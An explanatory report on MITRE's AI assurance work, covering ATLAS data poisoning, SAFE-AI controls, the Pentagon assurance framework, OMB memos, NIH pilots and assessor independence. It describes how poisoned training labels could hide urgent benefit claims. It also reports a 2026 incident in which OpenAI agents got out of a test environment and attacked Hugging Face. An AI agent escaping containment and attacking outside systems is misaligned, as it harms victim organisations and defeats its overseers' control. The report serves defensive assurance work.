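MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines data poisoning as modifying a dataset or its labels to embed vulnerabilities in models trained on it. The attacker may tamper with the data before the victim obtains it, or after getting into the victim's system. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, lists the technique's grade as "realized" and includes six mitigations.

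At the benefits agency, an attacker might change the labels on old claims so that the model learns to treat certain urgent cases as routine. One ATLAS mitigation, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data*, is to detect and remove poisoned data before training, and to continue doing so if the model keeps learning from new data.

Poisoned data is hard to find when there is little of it. Suppose someone has altered 20 of the agency's 200,000 old claims. A random check of 1,000 claims would miss all 20 about 90 percent of the time. Small amounts can still matter. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which replacing 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to repeat medical errors.

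SAFE-AI then gives the agency a list of controls:

| System element | Controls for data poisoning |
|---|---|
| Environment | Protect the network boundary (SC-7) and data in transit (SC-8) |
| AI platform | None listed |
| AI model | Protect data in transit (SC-8) |
| AI data | Limit what people can do without logging in (AC-14), turn off unneeded functions (CM-7), protect data in transit (SC-8), monitor the system (SI-4), validate inputs (SI-10) |

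The agency should look beyond this row because it omits SR-4, the provenance control, which calls for documenting where data came from and who has changed it. Kressel and colleagues list SR-4 in a separate row on the data supply chain. The platform column is empty, but their questions about monitoring the platform cover malicious data injected during training.

For SI-4, an assessor asks how the system detects false or altered training data, and how the agency knows that nobody poisoned the data before it arrived. For SI-10, the assessor asks how the agency checks that nobody has tampered with the data. Kressel and colleagues expect the answer to include hashes, short digital fingerprints that change when a file changes. A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since the agency took the fingerprint, but not that it was clean at that point.

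The agency could also test the trained model on claims carefully labeled by hand, as Kressel and colleagues suggest in their questions about the model. But this "ground truth" may be incomplete or unlike the data the system processes in use. If the hand-labeled claims include no examples of the disease the attacker chose, the model could pass the test and still delay every patient with that disease. The agency can reduce this risk by having clerks regularly review some of the claims that the model didn't flag.

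### Limits of an attack catalog

A catalog of known attacks will always lag behind new ones. Monthly releases shorten the delay for ATLAS, but SAFE-AI is a fixed document from April 2025. Its copy of the ATLAS matrix has 14 tactics and predates most of the work on agents. It still lists "LLM Plugin Compromise", which MITRE has since renamed "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A team using SAFE-AI should check the current version of ATLAS for techniques missing from its tables.

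A team also can't use ATLAS to estimate how often attacks happen. The 57 case studies aren't a representative sample, because they depend on what victims and researchers notice and choose to share. No one knows how many attempts failed or how many systems attackers left alone. Even a "realized" grade may be based on a single incident. The team has to base its likelihood ratings on other evidence, such as its own incident records.

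The catalog also focuses on attackers, and MITRE describes all 16 tactics by what "the adversary" is doing or trying to do. Kressel and colleagues say that accidents can have similar consequences and that defenders should address them too. Their table includes some accidents, such as configuration errors and biased data, but they leave fairness, explainability and reliability out of SAFE-AI's scope.

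The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the platform, so they were outside attackers to Hugging Face but a failure of OpenAI's own system. Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* calls the break-in the first publicly documented case of AI compromising an outside organization's live system without a human initiating the attack.

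ATLAS has no tactic for an agent that causes harm without an attacker behind it, but its techniques can still describe what such an agent does. The security firm Deepwatch matched the steps of the break-in to ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques by listing OpenAI's agent as the intruder. This works because the steps were mostly familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty to the agents' speed and autonomy, and recommends old precautions such as isolating systems that run code and monitoring credentials. A list of techniques is less useful to developers than to potential victims, because developers also need to know why an agent would start an attack that nobody asked for.

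SAFE-AI comes closer with its row on "excessive agency", which covers AI components that have more permissions, functions or freedom to act than they need. The controls include giving each component only the access its job requires and dividing duties so that no one account can do everything. Kressel and colleagues also recommend human approval for all actions. That would have been impractical at the pace of the Hugging Face break-in, where Chertoff Group counts roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds. Strict limits on access don't depend on a reviewer keeping up, but somebody has to set them in advance, and Kressel and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to anticipate all the ways an AI component's agency could cause problems.

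## How far federal agencies have taken up the process

An agency can adopt MITRE's process by carrying out its steps on real systems, or it can borrow ideas from the process for its own guidance. Its staff can also cite MITRE's work, which shows that they knew of it but not that they used it. The best public evidence is of borrowing, and the strongest case is a framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

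### The Pentagon's assurance framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for the Department of Defense to assure its AI. Five of the seven authors worked at the Chief Digital and AI Office, one at MITRE and one at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The framework is meant to address the gaps and repeated work that separate reviews can cause. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither tests whether a doctored image can make the robot move dangerously. Each office may also ask the developers to rerun tests or rewrite the same report.

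Their solution is to gather the evidence into assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a claim about the system is true. The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The developers divide this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence.

For the hypothetical benefits agency, one smaller claim might be that the model misses no more than one urgent claim in 1,000. The evidence would be a test on about 3,000 urgent claims with no misses. A second might be that clerks act on a flag within a day, and a third that somebody would notice if the miss rate rose. Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer find gaps. For example, test claims from only one state would not support a top-level claim about the whole country.

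The framework has three phases:

- **Prepare for assurance:** The developers start an assurance plan, describe the system and its foreseeable misuse, and define the claims. They also settle what evidence each claim needs, who will review it and how to maintain assurance later.
- **Establish assurance:** The team assesses the system, fixes what it finds and checks the fixes, as many times as necessary. Stakeholders then review the assurance case and decide whether to accept it. The system stays in this phase until they accept the top-level case.
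- **Maintain assurance:** Once the system is in use, the team monitors it, controls changes and deals with incidents. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears.

The approval step makes assurance depend partly on people's judgment. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. They set no minimum performance or maximum risk, and they leave developers to establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence. A developer could therefore write claims that are easy to prove. Stakeholders can reject them, but only if they know enough to see the problem.

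Kapusta and colleagues write that many of their concepts, including the assurance plan, align with MITRE's process. They wanted something more specific because MITRE had designed its process for many fields besides defense.

| | MITRE's process (2024) | Pentagon framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four steps, repeated as needed | Three phases, repeated as needed |
| Main documents | Assurance plan | Assurance plan and assurance cases |
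| What the evidence supports | Requirements and estimates of risk | Explicit claims, leading up to one about the whole system |
| Who decides | A regulator authorizes deployment | Stakeholders named in the plan accept the top-level case |
| Roles | A sample division of labor | Left to each organization |

The explicit claims are an improvement. A MITRE assurance plan could contain the same test results, but its readers would have to work out whether those results show that the system is good enough.

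However, Kapusta also co-wrote MITRE's process paper, so this is not independent uptake. The Pentagon probably paid for some of the work through MITRE, because the framework paper acknowledges money from a contract whose number also appears on MITRE's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024). The framework paper still shows that five of the office's staff found the ideas worth developing.

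Kapusta and colleagues call their paper a proposal, and it does not set policy. They say that people would need more detail on the steps, and on how they fit existing policies, before using it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is an example of actual policy. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A different office issued the manual, which took effect in December 2024, before the framework paper came out.

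### MITRE's work on defense testing

MITRE has a longer record with the Pentagon's developmental testing office, which sponsored the 2022 briefing on the future of AI testing. A MITRE team then developed SEPTAR (Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right) for the office, with input from other parts of the department, including the Chief Digital and AI Office and the operational testers (Pomales, 2023). In 2024, MITRE connected SEPTAR to model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a system in a shared digital model instead of separate documents.

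The office next worked with MITRE on a measure of trustworthiness. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a set of checklists on how a team designed and built its system. The test lead fills them in with the program manager and other experts. They do this for the last time before the program settles its test strategy. The 14 items in the checklist on detailed requirements include whether end users helped write the requirements, whether the team looked for bias early, and whether users can report a bad recommendation.

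Each answer leads to advice about testing. If the developers have defined the hardware's limits, the testers should test up to those limits; if not, the testers should push the hardware until it fails. If there is a written procedure for replacing the AI model, an AI expert should examine it; if not, the testers should ask to see the team retrain and redeploy the model during live testing.

The checklist would be useful to a tester new to AI, but it's less clear that it measures trustworthiness. Pomales and Charnetzki describe the metric as quantitative, yet their example produces recommendations rather than a number. They also borrow a definition of trustworthiness from a NIST glossary that covers only the protection of information and privacy, but their checklist covers much more. A team could do everything on the list and still build a model that makes too many mistakes. As of September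 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilots, which they hoped would inform Pentagon policy.

MITRE works closely with the testing office, but it is unclear which parts of the office's February 2025 guidebook, if any, came from MITRE. In April, staff from MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also runs FFRDCs, explained the office's guidance and tools together, according to a Defense Acquisition University notice, *DTE&A’s Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025). Institute staff presented the guidebook in a June webinar, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025). The guidebook also has less force than a manual. Jordan and Sparrow explain that the department's instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks add detail.

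### Advice to the White House budget office

Civilian agencies get their main instructions on using AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In December 2023, MITRE (2023) commented on OMB's draft of these instructions. It complained that the draft didn't treat AI assurance as a distinct concept and asked OMB to make assurance "a clearly visible building block". It suggested that each agency have a committee of experts review AI projects at set points during development, using the agency's existing review process if possible. It also wanted agencies to judge an AI system against current practice, which has errors and biases of its own, rather than against perfection.

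OMB issued the final version, memo M-24-10, in March 2024. The second Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. M-24-10 applied its strictest rules to AI that affects people's safety or rights, and M-25-21 applies similar rules to "high-impact" AI. Several of the required practices resemble parts of MITRE's process:

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Similar part of MITRE's process |
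|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required | Required | Discovering needs and ranking risks |
| Testing before use | Required, in a real-world context | Required | Evaluating risks |
| Review by people who didn't develop the system | Required as an independent evaluation | Required as part of the impact assessment | Independent testing |
| Monitoring after deployment | Required | Required | The plan's monitoring protocol |
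| Training and human oversight | Required | Required | Managing risks |

This resemblance is poor evidence of MITRE's influence. M-24-10 came out three months before MITRE published its process, and MITRE had noted that aspects of assurance were "scattered throughout" the draft memo. Both OMB and MITRE could also draw on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. OMB also went against MITRE's advice on at least one point. MITRE had asked it to reconsider making each agency's chief AI officer the vice-chair of its AI governance board, because this could keep agencies from using boards they already had, but the final memo kept the requirement.

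The memos and the process could still work well together. M-25-21 requires an agency to test a high-impact system before using it, but the agency has to decide which failures to look for. It could use MITRE's interviews and risk rankings to do so. However, M-25-21 dropped M-24-10's separate requirement to assess AI's effect on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination, so an agency that covered everything in MITRE's list of assurance needs would do more than the current memo requires.

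### The National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the clearest named example of a civilian agency using MITRE's assurance work. NIH (2026) describes pilots in which it and MITRE studied assurance on real uses of AI in biomedical research. NIH's record of the pilot report lists MITRE, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Massachusetts General Hospital and four universities (NIH, 2026).

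The pilots showed that researchers lacked clear guidance, standard tools and established tests, so they often built their own. NIH and MITRE recommend a shared AI assurance lab that would work with researchers on actual projects and turn the lessons into playbooks and benchmarks for others.

NIH doesn't say that its researchers followed MITRE's four steps, so this is evidence of collaboration rather than adoption. It's also slightly discouraging for MITRE that, nearly two years after it published a process anyone could repeat, researchers at an agency it works with still reported having no standard method. They may not have known about the process, or they may have needed something more specific to biomedical research.

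### The contract cuts of 2025

MITRE lost some of its civilian work early in the second Trump administration. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, reports that the company planned to lay off 442 of its roughly 10,000 workers. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, claimed to have cut $28.5 million from 11 MITRE contracts, but JoJack cautions that the office's published data contained many errors.

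The agencies on the list included NIH, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Several make the kind of health and benefits decisions that MITRE designed the process for, but JoJack doesn't say whether any of the contracts involved AI.

MITRE's assurance lab survived the cuts, though it may have lost staff or clients. MITRE (2025) still described the lab as part of its current work in September 2025. MITRE's work with NIH also continued, since the two published their joint recommendation a year after the cuts.

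### What federal programs ask for now

In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both (MITRE, 2025). The centers are supposed to develop evaluations and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, but their main job is to get AI agents built and adopted. NIST has since given them two projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to national problems in science and technology.

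MITRE describes assurance in similar terms. In August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Peters, said that independent testing and evaluation "are not barriers to adoption" but make large-scale adoption possible, a remark MITRE (2026) published in a newsletter. MITRE had also told OMB in 2023 to do more to encourage the use of AI, so it has not entirely changed its position to suit a new administration.

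Much of the government's own evaluation work now concerns models rather than particular uses of them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tests of models' general abilities, their usefulness for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and agents' resistance to new attacks. It also covers evaluations of Chinese models. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST started another program in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, whose first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. The program grades models on data that isn't available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which should make it harder for developers to train on the answers.

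In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House settled the details of the tests in August. The White House later declined to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

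These programs score models, so the benefits agency would still have to test its own system under M-25-21 to learn how many sick applicants the system misses.

### Evidence that assurance works

A common objection to assurance frameworks is that there is little evidence they help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* cites an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. MITRE has more evidence than that, since it ran five pilots and found serious faults in some of the systems. But the pilots had no comparison group, and good engineers using any process would probably have noticed that a hospital robot kept getting lost.

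A better test would compare teams. Researchers could plant 20 faults in copies of the same system, then have one team use MITRE's process and another, with the same budget, use the agency's normal tests. If the first team found 15 faults and the second found nine, the process would look useful, but the first team might just have been more skilled, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several teams and systems. They would also have to follow some systems in service, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

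The third-party framework doesn't yet have this kind of evidence either. Its developers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources, then interviewed experts. They call the results early evidence and say larger and longer studies are necessary.

MITRE's defenders can reply that agencies are deploying AI now and can't wait for those studies. The process also builds on established safety methods. These are good reasons to use it on systems that could do serious harm, but weaker reasons to use it everywhere, because assurance takes money and expert time that an agency could spend on ordinary testing. In its 2023 comments, MITRE warned that agencies were probably underestimating the resources needed to assure AI properly, and called for pilots to work out the cost.

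### MITRE's independence

The other main objection is that MITRE advises agencies, builds systems for them and assesses systems. On its website, MITRE offers to create AI prototypes for agencies and, in the same list, to set "the gold standard for AI assurance". When it opened its lab in 2024, MITRE promised agencies "objective, independent analysis". A MITRE engineer may find it hard to fail a prototype that a colleague built, or to say that MITRE's own guidance is bad.

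MITRE usually answers that its status removes the commercial motive. It cites the ban on competing with industry, its lack of owners and shareholders, and a prohibition on lobbying. The Federation of American Scientists finds this persuasive enough to propose FFRDCs, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency currently has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. FFRDCs could catch mistakes, and they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would examine. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

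These rules guard well against an assessor favoring a paying vendor or disparaging a competitor. They protect much less when MITRE built the system, or when the agency paying MITRE is eager to deploy it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* counts assessors as third parties only if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that standard, MITRE was a third party when it tested a company's microscope, but not when it tested its own hospital robot.

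Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the independence of the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI use. When MITRE has helped build a system, an agency can reduce the conflict of interest by having its own testers or another FFRDC repeat the most important tests. It could also record in the assurance plan which approvers helped build the system.
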